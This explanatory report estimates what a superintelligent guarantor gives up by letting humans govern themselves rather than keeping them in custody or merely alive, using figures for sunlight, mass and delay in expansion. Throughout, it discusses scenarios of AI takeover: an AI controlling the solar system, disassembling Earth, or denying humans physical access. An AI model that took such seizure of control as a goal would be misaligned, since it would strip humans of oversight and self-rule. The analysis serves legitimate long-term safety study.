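# The Cost of Guaranteeing Humans Self-Government Rather Than Mere Survival

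## Define the two guarantees and the kinds of cost

The cost of guaranteeing humans self-government is what the world gives up when a party far more powerful than humanity promises people that they will run their own affairs, in addition to promising that they will survive. The subject comes from writing about superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that civilisations with such an AI would also have efficient space travel, self-copying probes and computers able to run vast numbers of simulated human histories. Whoever controlled all this, whether an AI, a coalition or an institution, could keep or break a promise to humans at will. This report calls that party the guarantor.

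Suppose a superintelligence controls the solar system and ten billion people live on Earth. It could keep them all safe in its care, treating their illnesses, growing their food, settling their quarrels and kindly deciding what they may build and how many children they may have. Or it could leave Earth to them and stay out while they write their own laws. Ten billion people live in either case. What does the second option cost that the first does not?

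In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) find early versions of this question in science fiction. They also cite Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1998), in which machines and enhanced humans pursue their goals away from Earth while ordinary humans keep the planet for their own ambitions. Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its vicinity for humans and other earthly life, and turning the rest of the reachable cosmos into whatever has the most moral value.

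### What else Earth and the Sun could be for

A reserve is the territory or share of resources that the guarantor sets aside for humans. It costs something only if somebody could use it for something else. Sunlight is the clearest example. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might capture the whole output of its star. He knew that a solid sphere would be unstable and had in mind a swarm of solar collectors in orbit, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts. A full Dyson swarm has enough collectors to cover the star in all directions, according to *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of how collisions grind such swarms down. A planet inside a full swarm would therefore get no sunlight unless the builders left a gap for it.

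The captured energy could run digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that some of them might be sentient or have other grounds for moral or political status. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, write that software can copy itself quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and that many would need less income than a human for the same standard of living. Some might be what they call super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do.

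The largest stock of resources with rival uses lies outside the solar system. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are steadily becoming impossible to reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that something leaving Earth today at light speed could reach. On the standard cosmological model, this region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can now observe.

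### Whose decision stands

A survival guarantee is a promise that humans will not go extinct. It doesn't cover who decides how they live, and on a lax reading it could be met even if everyone now alive died. The discussion beneath *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of a stingy superintelligence that lets this happen and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

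Custody offers a good deal more. A more powerful party keeps humans alive and well but makes the decisions that matter. The LessWrong essay describes a similar arrangement as a likely outcome. In that future, people live well under superintelligent governance, but they have a tiny share of the universe's resources and no prospect of ever getting the rest.

A self-government guarantee promises that humans will make and enforce their own collective decisions within the reserve. It differs from custody on five matters.

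| Matter | Custody | Self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The guarantor writes it, or can strike down what humans write | Humans write it and enforce it |
| Borders | The guarantor decides who enters and leaves | Humans decide, within any limits that the promise states |
| Reproduction | The guarantor sets the size of the population | Humans decide, and support their children from the reserve |
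| Technology | The guarantor permits or forbids | Humans decide what to build, including things the guarantor thinks unwise |
| Local resources | The guarantor allots them | Humans spend them, well or badly |

Humans govern themselves on a matter if their decision stands when the guarantor disagrees. If the guarantor may overrule a vote on family size, reproduction is in custody, even if the guarantor consults people, holds votes and nearly always follows the result. A promise can also mix the two, for example by leaving humans every law except those on weapons that could reach beyond the reserve. Anyone estimating the cost of a mixed promise should state which matters they assume humans control.

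A self-government guarantee would let humans make their own choices, but only because a superintelligence refrains from controlling them. One may doubt whether this is really self-government. An example from Bostrom suggests how it could be. Some parents hope their child will take over the family farm, and they could legally inject the child with a serum that would ensure it. They might decline out of respect for the child's autonomy and go on hoping. The child then really does choose, although only because the parents hold back.

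*Permanent Disempowerment* argues that any lasting human future lies within superintelligent governance, and that this need not rob people of their decisions, since humans also obey physics in every detail and physics does not coerce them. This argument would nearly erase the distinction between guaranteeing self-government and guaranteeing survival. The comparison seems to hold only in part, because a guarantor, unlike the laws of physics, can change its conduct in response to a parliament's vote. A self-government guarantee is a promise not to use that power to reverse the result.

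Self-rule does not depend on the size of the reserve. Baum and Owe would set aside the whole solar system, or potentially the whole Milky Way, but they treat what happens on Earth as a separate variable and leave it open. Under their scheme, humans could therefore have a galaxy-sized reserve and still live in custody. Conversely, a guarantor could give the inhabitants of one island full authority over all five matters but no energy beyond the sunlight that falls on the island, which would leave them poor but self-governing. A custodian might not be able to make up for missing authority by adding territory. Bostrom thinks that resources satisfy human values rather quickly, because people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred.

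Self-government is also much less than control over the whole future. *Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, proposes walling off Earth or the solar system for humans forever, and a commenter on the essay distinguishes between humanity surviving and humanity keeping control of the future. People who govern such a reserve have something in between, since they might rule Earth but have no say over the rest of the universe.

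### Four kinds of cost

Resources set aside are the matter and energy that a reserve withholds from everyone else. Their opportunity cost is the value of their best alternative use. For sunlight, that cost is zero when nobody else could collect it, but becomes high once a swarm of solar collectors could.

A delay cost arises when the guarantee makes expansion into space start later or go more slowly. If the quickest way to build an industrial base is to dig up Earth, any promise to protect Earth slows construction. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment* suggests that the least costly way to avoid this might be to digitise everyone at once and give them bodies again when convenient, because every few years of delay put another galaxy out of reach. Ord estimates a higher loss, about three galaxies a year. Self-government can add further delay if the guarantor has to wait for humans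 to agree on something, such as where the reserve ends.

Welfare forgone is the good that other minds would have got from the same resources. A digital mind that already exists and has to run more slowly for lack of power has lost something, on almost any view that counts its interests, but moral philosophers dispute whether a mind that is never created has lost anything.

Harms left unstopped are the cruelties and accidents that a custodian would have prevented but a self-governing reserve allows. Another comment on *Sanctuary for Humans* points out that if everyone gets a share of the universe to run, the 0.1% of people who want a thing to exist can make it in their own share, even if 95% strongly want it not to exist. Its example is someone who tortures copies of a controversial political figure. The custody that *Permanent Disempowerment* describes protects the superintelligence from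 any damage by making humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world. A guarantor that promises self-government gives up at least some of that protection. Although one star system is almost nothing compared with 20 billion galaxies, a tortured copy suffers just as much however large the universe is.

Resources, time and welfare overlap, so an estimate that adds all of them together counts some losses more than once. Suppose the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 2×10^17 watts in Ord's figures, would otherwise run digital minds at 20 watts each, roughly what a human brain uses. The loss can be stated as 2×10^17 watts or as 10^16 minds that do not run, but adding the two would count it twice, because the watts would have powered those minds. Delay raises the same problem if a galaxy that moves out of reach is counted both as lost matter and as the lives that matter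 could have supported. Harms are counted separately because the sunlight would not have been used to produce them.

### Count only the difference

The rule for the whole estimate is to count only the difference between the two guarantees, to measure it against a named alternative use, and to say who bears it. As a formula:

extra cost = cost of self-government − cost of custody

Both terms must assume the same alternative use. The formula uses custody rather than bare survival as the baseline because custody keeps people well. If the baseline were a guarantor that restarts humanity from stored genomes, the cost of self-government would include keeping ten billion people alive and comfortable, which has nothing to do with who governs them. Anyone who prefers to start from bare survival can calculate the cost in two steps, from survival to custody and then from custody to self-government, but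 only the second step measures the cost of self-government.

A cost in the sum can be negative. For example, a guarantor that withdraws from Earth no longer has to run the courts and hospitals there. The saving is probably modest, since *Permanent Disempowerment* predicts that the superintelligent infrastructure supporting a good human life will take only a fraction of the resources humanity receives.

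Estimates are clearer when they state who bears each cost, because two with the same total can describe very different arrangements. The resources and time would otherwise have gone to the plans of the guarantor or of the digital minds it would have supported. Harms that go unstopped fall mostly on those inside the reserve, including children, animals and any digital minds that humans run there, who may have had no say in the bargain.

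In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that Earth takes up about 4.5×10^-10 of the area around the Sun. For a superintelligence, leaving a gap for Earth in a Dyson shell would mean giving up that fraction of its income, which is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that rich people do not hand over $77 just because they would hardly miss it. His estimate fits his question, whether a superintelligence would spare Earth at all, but it could mislead if applied to a different one.

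The $77 is the cost of keeping humans alive on a sunlit planet, whoever governs it. Custody on Earth needs the same sunlight through the same gap, so guaranteeing self-government instead adds nothing to the cost of sunlight.

The answer depends on the form of custody. Suppose the guarantor would otherwise house the ten billion in sealed habitats and supply each person with an assumed 10 kilowatts for food, air and everything else. That comes to 10^14 watts, compared with the 2×10^17 watts of sunlight that reach Earth. Self-government on a sunlit Earth then costs 99.95% of the full amount, so the $77 figure is right to within four cents. The same promise about the same planet can therefore cost nothing or nearly $77, depending on the baseline, which the person quoting the figure never stated.

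The alternative use of the Sun matters as much as the baseline. *On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun as a store of mass-energy from which to make computers. A civilisation with that plan cannot keep Earth lit just by leaving a gap in a shell around the Sun. It has to leave the star alone or light the planet in some other way. If it leaves the star alone, what it gives up rises from about one part in two billion of the Sun's light to the whole Sun. Readers cannot tell which of these losses an estimate refers to if it describes humans only as "using up" a solar system.

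Measuring the resources in the whole reserve, instead of the difference between self-government and custody, still gives an upper limit on that difference, because custody's resource use can't be negative. If the limit is negligible, no further comparison of resources is needed. But a limit that seems too high doesn't show that self-government itself adds much, because custody might use just as much.

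### Three answers

Some think the extra cost is negligible because the universe is so large. *Sanctuary for Humans* compares one star system with perhaps a septillion, and Baum and Owe think the loss to the rest of the cosmos could be extremely small. Others think the cost is real but worth accepting. Their view follows the pattern of Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which gives humans 0.01% of resources at a loss of about 0.01% by total utilitarian standards. Still others think the cost is too high. They cite delay or digital welfare, which matter most on a scale-sensitive view (one on which using twice the resources well is about twice as good, without limit), or harms that nobody outside could stop.

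Some of the arguments for the last answer count against custody as well as self-government. On the simple utilitarian view that Shulman and Bostrom describe but do not adopt, humans ought to transfer everything to existing super-beneficiaries and, once humans are no longer useful, perish. That view rules out both guarantees, so it gives no reason to prefer custody. The argument from unstopped harm does give a reason, because a custodian could keep ten billion people alive and stop the torturer among them.

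## Count the matter and energy set aside

Watts are a convenient common measure for reserves because they can be used for a dinner, a planet or a galaxy. The table starts with food for everyone now alive and ends with 0.01% of the affectable universe, the share humans get in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. The power figures for the Sun, the Milky Way and all the stars within reach come from Ord.

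| Reserve | Power | Multiple of the row above | Compared with the Sun's output | Share of all starlight within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8.2 billion people | 8.2×10^11 W | | 2×10^-15 | 2×10^-35 |
| Earth with its sunlight | 1.8×10^17 W | 220,000 | 4.5×10^-10 | 4.5×10^-30 |
| The solar system | 4×10^26 W | 2.2 billion | 1 | 10^-20 |
| The Milky Way | 4×10^37 W | 100 billion | 10^11 | 10^-9 |
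| 0.01% of the affectable universe | 4×10^42 W | 100,000 | 10^16 | 10^-4 |

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8.2 billion people need 8.2×10^11 watts. Dividing by the Sun's 4×10^26 watts gives 2×10^-15.

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4×10^6 metres. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 1.5×10^11 metres. The disc covers π(6.4×10^6)² / 4π(1.5×10^11)² of that sphere, or about 4.5×10^-10. Earth receives that fraction of the Sun's output, which is 1.8×10^17 watts. Ord rounds this to 2×10^17.

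Counting objects instead of light gives smaller shares. The affectable universe has between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so one star is at most 10^-21 of the total. One galaxy out of 20 billion is 5×10^-11. The Sun and the Milky Way are brighter than the average star and galaxy, so their shares of the light are at least ten times their shares by count. The last row equals two million galaxies of average size.

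If survival means only food energy and self-government means a sunlit Earth, self-government takes 220,000 times as much power as survival, but less than half a billionth of what the Sun gives off. That share is the number to use for what everyone else gives up. The ratio matters to someone who wants to keep as many people alive as possible on a fixed supply of light, because Earth's sunlight could feed 1.8 quadrillion people if it turned into food without loss.

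The ratio is also fragile because it assumes perfectly efficient food production. *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (Clamons, 2025) starts from a finding that crops, timber and grazing land store about 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year. That equals about 1,700 gigawatts of chemical energy, or 2,200 after a correction for growth in farming since 2007. If plants store 10% of the light they absorb, they absorb 22,000 gigawatts, which is 27 times what human bodies burn. One of the article's reviewers adds that the best plants store only about 1% of the light that falls on them. At that rate, food for 8.2 billion people needs at least 8.2×10^13 watts of sunlight, and the ratio of Earth's total sunlight to human needs falls from 220,000 to about 2,200. The share hardly changes, since setting aside the sunlight needed for food lowers Earth's total by less than a tenth of a percent.

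### Earth's share depends on the total

Anyone building computers or space probes needs matter as well as light. Earth has about 3×10^-6 of the solar system's mass, a share nearly 7,000 times as large as its share of the sunlight. Almost all the rest of the mass is in the Sun, which an early builder can't take apart.

Earth has about 0.2% of the total mass of the planets. Most of the rest is in Jupiter, which Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, allow might be unusable because of its gravity. Earth has about half the mass of the four inner rocky planets. Venus has 0.82 Earth masses, Mars 0.11 and Mercury 0.06. The small bodies add little. Elvis and Milligan put the asteroid belt at about 3×10^18 tonnes, which is one part in 2,000 of Earth's 6×10^21. They also call it half a percent, which is ten times too high. The Kuiper Belt beyond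 Neptune may hold a tenth of an Earth mass.

A promise to spare Earth could deny a builder in the inner solar system half the nearby rock. The real loss is probably smaller, since the builder may not need Earth's rock. Mercury alone, spread over a sphere at its present distance from the Sun, would provide nearly 8 kilograms per square metre, which is plenty for thin solar collectors. Pulling Mercury apart would also take about a seventh as much energy per kilogram as pulling Earth apart, because Mercury's gravity is weaker.

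Location matters more than mass at this stage. According to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI would start on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans as coolant and make rock into probes. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* likewise thinks the real sacrifice is in not turning Earth into an industrial base right away. That sacrifice is mostly a delay, because other rock is available later.

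Earth also looks more valuable to a builder who can use matter as fuel. Ord notes that stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. At that rate, Earth's mass would yield about 3×10^40 joules, roughly a million times the energy of the sunlight the planet will intercept over the next five billion years. Earth would still be only three millionths of the solar system's fuel.

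The share of resources lost by reserving the whole solar system depends on how far the guarantor can travel. *On Eating the Sun* observes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so a guarantor confined to that neighbourhood would lose nearly everything. A guarantor able to spread across the affectable universe would lose about 10^-20 of the starlight. Ord calculates that ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can, or about 20 million galaxies' worth. The Milky Way would then be 5×10^-8 of the galaxies within reach, which is a thousand times its share at light speed but still very little.

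### Keeping Earth lit and cool

Sparing Earth can mean giving up more sunlight than the amount that lands on it. The page accompanying If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains that collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to move faster than Earth to stay in orbit, so a gap that follows Earth is possible but hard to arrange. At Mercury's distance, a collector circles the Sun in 88 days. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so the builders couldn't clear the way just by leaving one ring empty. They could perhaps make each collector turn edge-on whenever it passed between the Sun and Earth.

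The gap also has to be much wider than Earth, because the Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth and light reaches us from the whole side facing us. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay, points out that the usual calculation wrongly treats the Sun as a point. At Mercury's distance, a gap that left Earth a full view of the Sun would be about 860,000 kilometres across and would let through 1.4×10^-5 of the Sun's light, 30,000 times as much as lands on Earth.

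A swarm closer to the Sun needs a gap that takes up a larger fraction of its surface, 4.4×10^-4 at a tenth of Earth's distance. Builders may well prefer to be that close, because *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds that adding mass beyond a small sphere brings very little extra return. They could recover most of the surplus light by placing more collectors further out, beside the beam that goes to Earth. With enough of these collectors, the loss falls back towards 4.5×10^-10.

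Heat is a harder problem than shade. A swarm that uses the Sun's energy must eventually radiate it away as waste heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives a temperature of a few hundred kelvin for a complete shell at about Earth's distance. If the swarm lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, the infrared energy reaching Earth would about equal what now arrives as sunlight, as another reader of Yudkowsky noticed. A gap in the swarm would add ordinary sunlight to that infrared.

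Doubling the heat a planet must radiate multiplies the temperature at which it radiates by the fourth root of two, a 19% increase. Earth's would rise from 255 to 303 kelvin, a warming of 48 degrees before any atmospheric feedback. Cooler radiators wouldn't help, since the same total energy has to leave. Moving the swarm outside Earth's orbit would surround Earth with warm machinery, so that wouldn't help either unless the swarm's inner surfaces gave off very little infrared.

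The reader who raised the problem suggests directing the infrared elsewhere or shielding Earth from it. The shield might be a filter that passes visible light and reflects infrared, placed about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where it could keep pace with the planet. To cover a swarm as wide as Mercury's orbit, it would need to be roughly 1.3 million kilometres across. At an assumed kilogram per square metre, it would weigh about 10^15 tonnes, or 0.04% of the asteroid belt. Someone would have to maintain it forever, but a civilisation that can enclose a star could presumably spare the material and upkeep.

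With artificial light, the builders would not need to leave a gap, and a civilisation that wants the Sun's matter would not have to give up the whole star. Lamps fuelled by fusion could supply 1.8×10^17 watts for five billion years from about 9×10^19 kilograms of hydrogen, or 5×10^-11 of the Sun's mass, assuming that half the energy becomes light. Earth would still need something heavy to orbit in the Sun's place.

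The energy set aside could be smaller still. By Clamons's figures, plants and plankton absorb only about 2.4×10^14 watts, roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and most of the rest keeps the planet warm. The swarm's waste heat could do some of that warming. But whoever runs the lamps that replace sunlight can turn them off, so people who depend on those lamps have less control over their own affairs than people who depend on the Sun.

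Redirecting extra starlight to Earth could not make it a much larger reserve because, as *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) points out, the added light would heat the planet. An extra 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 1.2×10^15 watts, would warm it by roughly 0.7 degrees. That much power is about a hundred times what humanity now controls, so there is room to grow, but a population that wanted far more energy would have to use it away from Earth.

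### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He is answering people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that cared nothing for humans would do slightly better by taking the sunlight, and the size of the solar system gives it no reason to accept less. He stresses that the comparison is narrow. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, and whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. If he spent that much on every possible project, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them. The page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the nearest anthill, which hardly anybody keeps supplied with sugar, although the sugar would cost almost nothing.

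Yudkowsky does not think humans could buy the sunlight either, since a superintelligence could probably make better use of it. Some LessWrong readers disagreed. One pointed out that workers regularly get more than $77 out of billionaires, and that compromise usually takes fewer resources than war. Others replied that this depends on humans keeping enough power, or enough legal protection, to deter an AI from taking their property. Both sides can accept the same estimate of how much energy an AI would give up by leaving humans the sunlight, but they disagree about whether an indifferent AI would do it.

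The comparison therefore shows that a request can be refused even if granting it would take few resources, but not that granting this one would take many. Yudkowsky himself says that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's bodies running if something wanted to do that. A guarantor considering a promise to humans already wants this to some extent, so it may agree because the promise would take so few resources.

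With so little to set aside, even a faint motive could be enough. One LessWrong commenter suggests that the AI might put the chance that it is in a simulation, being tested on whether it spares its creators, well above 4.5×10^-10. The comparison illustrates the scale, but the argument needs more than a small probability, because a test might also reward the opposite behaviour.

The $77 figure also assumes that the guarantor owns only the Sun. Another commenter objects that the total should include the rest of the reachable universe, which would lower the share by a factor of about 10^20. Ord's figures give the same factor, which reduces Arnault's payment to less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. The payment would be higher than $77 if the builders used a single layer of collectors at Mercury's distance and never recovered the surplus light. The gap would then cost Arnault $2.3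 million, which is still only about 0.001% of his fortune.

### A galaxy, or most of a solar system

Bostrom has proposed a far larger reserve. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI built to do whatever is morally right, which discovers that this means maximizing the balance of pleasure over suffering. It might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

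Bostrom would prefer to set aside a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", and let the AI have everything else. Humans and other animals could flourish there for billions of years and perhaps develop into something greater. By his count, this would leave a hundred billion galaxies to be used for pleasure. Ord estimates that the affectable universe has only a fifth as many galaxies, which raises the preserve's share from 10^-11 to 5×10^-11. Baum and Owe cite the proposal as a forerunner of their Earth-Cosmos Binary.

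Reserving a galaxy for humans would give each person now alive the light of about twelve Suns. It would set aside 100 billion times as much matter and energy as reserving the solar system, and it would leave their descendants far more room, but it would not give them any more authority.

The mathematician Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects to measuring the loss as a fraction. He thinks other galaxies have no bearing on the AI programmer's decision about the Milky Way, because they fare the same either way. In his example, the preserve holds 10^24 thriving beings where 10^45 even happier ones could have lived. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doubts only that it fits with giving morality great weight.

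His objection would also apply to a much smaller reserve. If 10^45 beings could live on the light of the Milky Way, Earth's sunlight could support about 4.5×10^24 of them. Anyone who accepts such estimates and measures the loss in beings rather than fractions will consider reserving Earth's sunlight a large loss too. The shares in the table can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether possible beings who never live have lost anything.

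Elvis and Milligan propose that, while economic growth remains exponential, humanity limit itself to using one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. The limit covers planets, moons, comets and asteroids, but excludes the Sun and perhaps Jupiter.

Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because use at that level has to double just three more times to reach everything. At 3.5% growth a year, use doubles every 20 years. They estimate that it would reach an eighth after 400 years and that total exhaustion would follow 60 years later. At that rate, the Kuiper Belt would add only about 60 years and the distant Oort cloud of comets another 80.

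The permitted eighth is still very large. Elvis and Milligan assume that the asteroid belt is 30% iron, like Earth as a whole, which gives about 10^18 tonnes of iron. An eighth of that is over a million times the 82 billion tonnes in known reserves on Earth. They calculate that even without the four largest asteroids, the eighth would be enough for two million rings of iron girders around the Sun at Earth's distance.

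Elvis and Milligan would allow heavier use in one place in exchange for restraint in another, so not every moon and asteroid would have to stay seven-eighths intact. They suggest measuring planets by surface area and asteroids by mass. Applying the rule by mass to the four inner planets instead would let builders use up to a quarter of an Earth mass, enough to take all of Mercury and Mars. Sparing Earth would not reduce that allowance, because the rule already puts more than Earth's mass off limits.

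Wilderness differs from a human reserve, however. Elvis and Milligan allow study and short visits but not regular use as a resource, so their seven-eighths would be closed to human industry as well as to everyone else's. Humans could govern themselves without such a wilderness. Elvis and Milligan mainly want to stop future generations from running out of materials, whereas *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist paradigm in which people have duties towards planets and moons themselves.

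That reason is weaker for a guarantor that can travel between stars. Elvis and Milligan treat the solar system as closed because they see no accessible frontier beyond it without new physics, and they would drop the rule if growth reliably stopped. Their safety margin also depends on slow growth. If a superintelligent economy doubled every year instead of every 20 years, it would go from using an eighth of the solar system to using all of it in three years.

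## Count the time lost

The accelerating expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so the later a ship leaves, the fewer galaxies it can ever reach. Each year of delay shrinks the radius of the affectable universe, now about 16.5 billion light years, by about one light year. Because volume varies with the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8×10^-10, of the total volume.

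Ord gives the annual loss as one part in 5 billion, and also as about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion, or 1.5×10^-10. The two figures differ only because of rounding, and the estimates below use the second.

Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach of ships travelling at light speed. Ships limited to a tenth of that speed could reach 20 million galaxies, and would lose one about every 330 years. The share lost each year hardly changes with speed, because the range of slower ships starts smaller and shrinks in proportion. Ord finds that this holds for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

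The rate works for delays of up to tens of millions of years. Beyond that, the loss no longer grows linearly. Ord puts it at about 20% for a billion years and 80% for ten billion. After 150 billion years, a ship could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. All of this assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, the loss from delay may be much smaller.

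The galaxies a civilisation would lose by waiting a year are the ones that would have taken longest to reach. At light speed, it could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. By an extension of the same calculation, a ship leaving today would need roughly 400 billion years to reach the galaxies that a ship leaving next year would miss. Anyone who cares only about the next few billion years therefore loses almost nothing by waiting.

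### Reserves measured in time

Setting aside a reserve and leaving late both reduce the share of the universe that others can use, so one can be converted into the other:

equivalent delay = share set aside ÷ 1.5×10^-10 per year

| Reserve | Share set aside | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5×10^-30 | a trillionth of a second |
| One star, by count | 10^-21 | 0.2 milliseconds |
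| The Sun, by its light | 10^-20 | 2 milliseconds |
| The Milky Way, counted as one galaxy | 5×10^-11 | 4 months |
| The Milky Way, by its light | 10^-9 | 7 years |
| 0.01% of the affectable universe | 10^-4 | 670,000 years |

The second row uses the low estimate of 10^21 stars within reach. With 10^23 stars, giving up one of them would equal two microseconds.

For a reserve as small as Earth or the solar system, nearly all of the loss depends on whether the reserve slows expansion, and very little on what it contains. Reserving the solar system for humans and delaying the first ships by six hours would lose the equivalent of about a hundred million stars, all but one of them because of the delay. A year's delay would lose the equivalent of at least 150 billion stars.

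The larger the reserve, the more its contents matter relative to the delay. Setting aside the Milky Way gives up about as much as a delay of a few months or years would, so an estimate has to include both losses. If the reserve were 0.01% of everything, its contents would outweigh any delay shorter than hundreds of thousands of years.

### What a launch needs

How much a reserve near the Sun could slow expansion depends on what expansion needs there. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed answer in *Eternity in six hours*. They ask whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, in order to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. If humans could settle other galaxies fairly easily, aliens in millions of galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now.

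Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart. Machines first build one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the energy collected goes into throwing material into space, and most of the rest into processing it. Half of the material is usable for solar collectors, and a batch takes five years to make and put into orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury to lift more material. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. A Dyson swarm would replace it at about Mercury's present distance from the Sun.

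The swarm then powers the launches. Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, accelerate the probes so they don't need to carry launch fuel. Each probe still needs a way to slow down on arrival. It also carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and whatever else the new settlement needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams. They also calculate launch times for one of 500 tonnes, the mass of a design published in 1980.

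| Way of slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached | Launch time with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

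These are the times needed if the swarm's entire output goes into launching. The counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright galaxies and account for the expansion of space slowing the probes.

The replicator's mass is the weakest assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg base their 30-gram figure on an analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and grow into large structures. Nobody knows how to build a machine like that. But even if the replicators weighed 500 tonnes and the launches took 11,400 years, leaving Earth its share of the sunlight would add less than three minutes.

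Hurrying to launch could also be a mistake, judging by the table. Probes that leave at 99% of light speed reach 36 times as many galaxies as probes that leave at 50%. A guarantor that spent a million years learning to build the faster probes would lose about 0.02% of the reachable universe.

### A planet with a vote, a solar system with a veto

The guarantor could build the swarm even if a self-governing Earth refused to sell it anything, provided it already had a small factory in space. The first square kilometre of panels would deliver about 3 gigawatts, roughly as much as three large nuclear reactors, and everything needed after that would come from Mercury.

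Earth's industry could still save some time by sending a larger first shipment. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, each five-year cycle multiplies the area of the collectors several hundred times, so starting with 1,000 square kilometres instead of one would save about one cycle. If a human parliament refused the larger shipment, the delay would mean losing about 15 galaxies, or less than a billionth of the total. Even if demolishing Earth somehow saved the whole 31 years, sparing it would mean losing 94 galaxies, or 5×10^-9 of the total.

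If humans governed the whole solar system, the reserve would also include Mercury and the Sun. The loss would depend on what they could veto.

If humans can forbid anyone to use the solar system's resources but can't stop ships from leaving, the guarantor could build its swarm around another star. Launching one of the 35-tonne fission probes takes about 10^21 joules, equal to two and a half years of all the power humanity now controls, or an hour and a half of the sunlight that falls on Earth. At half the speed of light, the probe would reach Alpha Centauri in about nine years. If it found a small planet or enough asteroids there, it could carry out the same plan nine years late and would lose about 26 galaxies to the delay.

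The real difference may be even smaller. Armstrong and Sandberg think dust inside the Milky Way might make it impractical to launch probes at other galaxies directly from the Sun. If so, the probes would have to start from staging points thousands of light years away, and expansion would pass through other star systems anyway.

A veto over departures costs more, because the loss keeps growing for as long as humans say no. Ten years of refusal costs 30 galaxies and a thousand years costs 3,000, which is still only 1.5×10^-7 of the total. A refusal that never ends costs everything outside the solar system. An estimate therefore needs two terms:

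loss ≈ 1.5×10^-10 × expected years of delay + chance that nobody ever leaves

The second term, the chance that a veto lasts forever, can easily be larger than the first. If a veto is likely to last a century but has a one-in-a-million chance of being permanent, the century adds 1.5×10^-8 to the expected loss, while the chance of permanence adds 10^-6, as much as 6,700 years of waiting. An agreement that left launch sites outside human control would remove the second term. Humans would also need to consent only once, since a later parliament could not recall probes already travelling at close to the speed of light.

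### While industry is still on Earth

Before a guarantor has a factory on Mercury, it has to develop the technology and build the first machines, presumably on Earth, where it might need land, electricity and permission from whoever governs.

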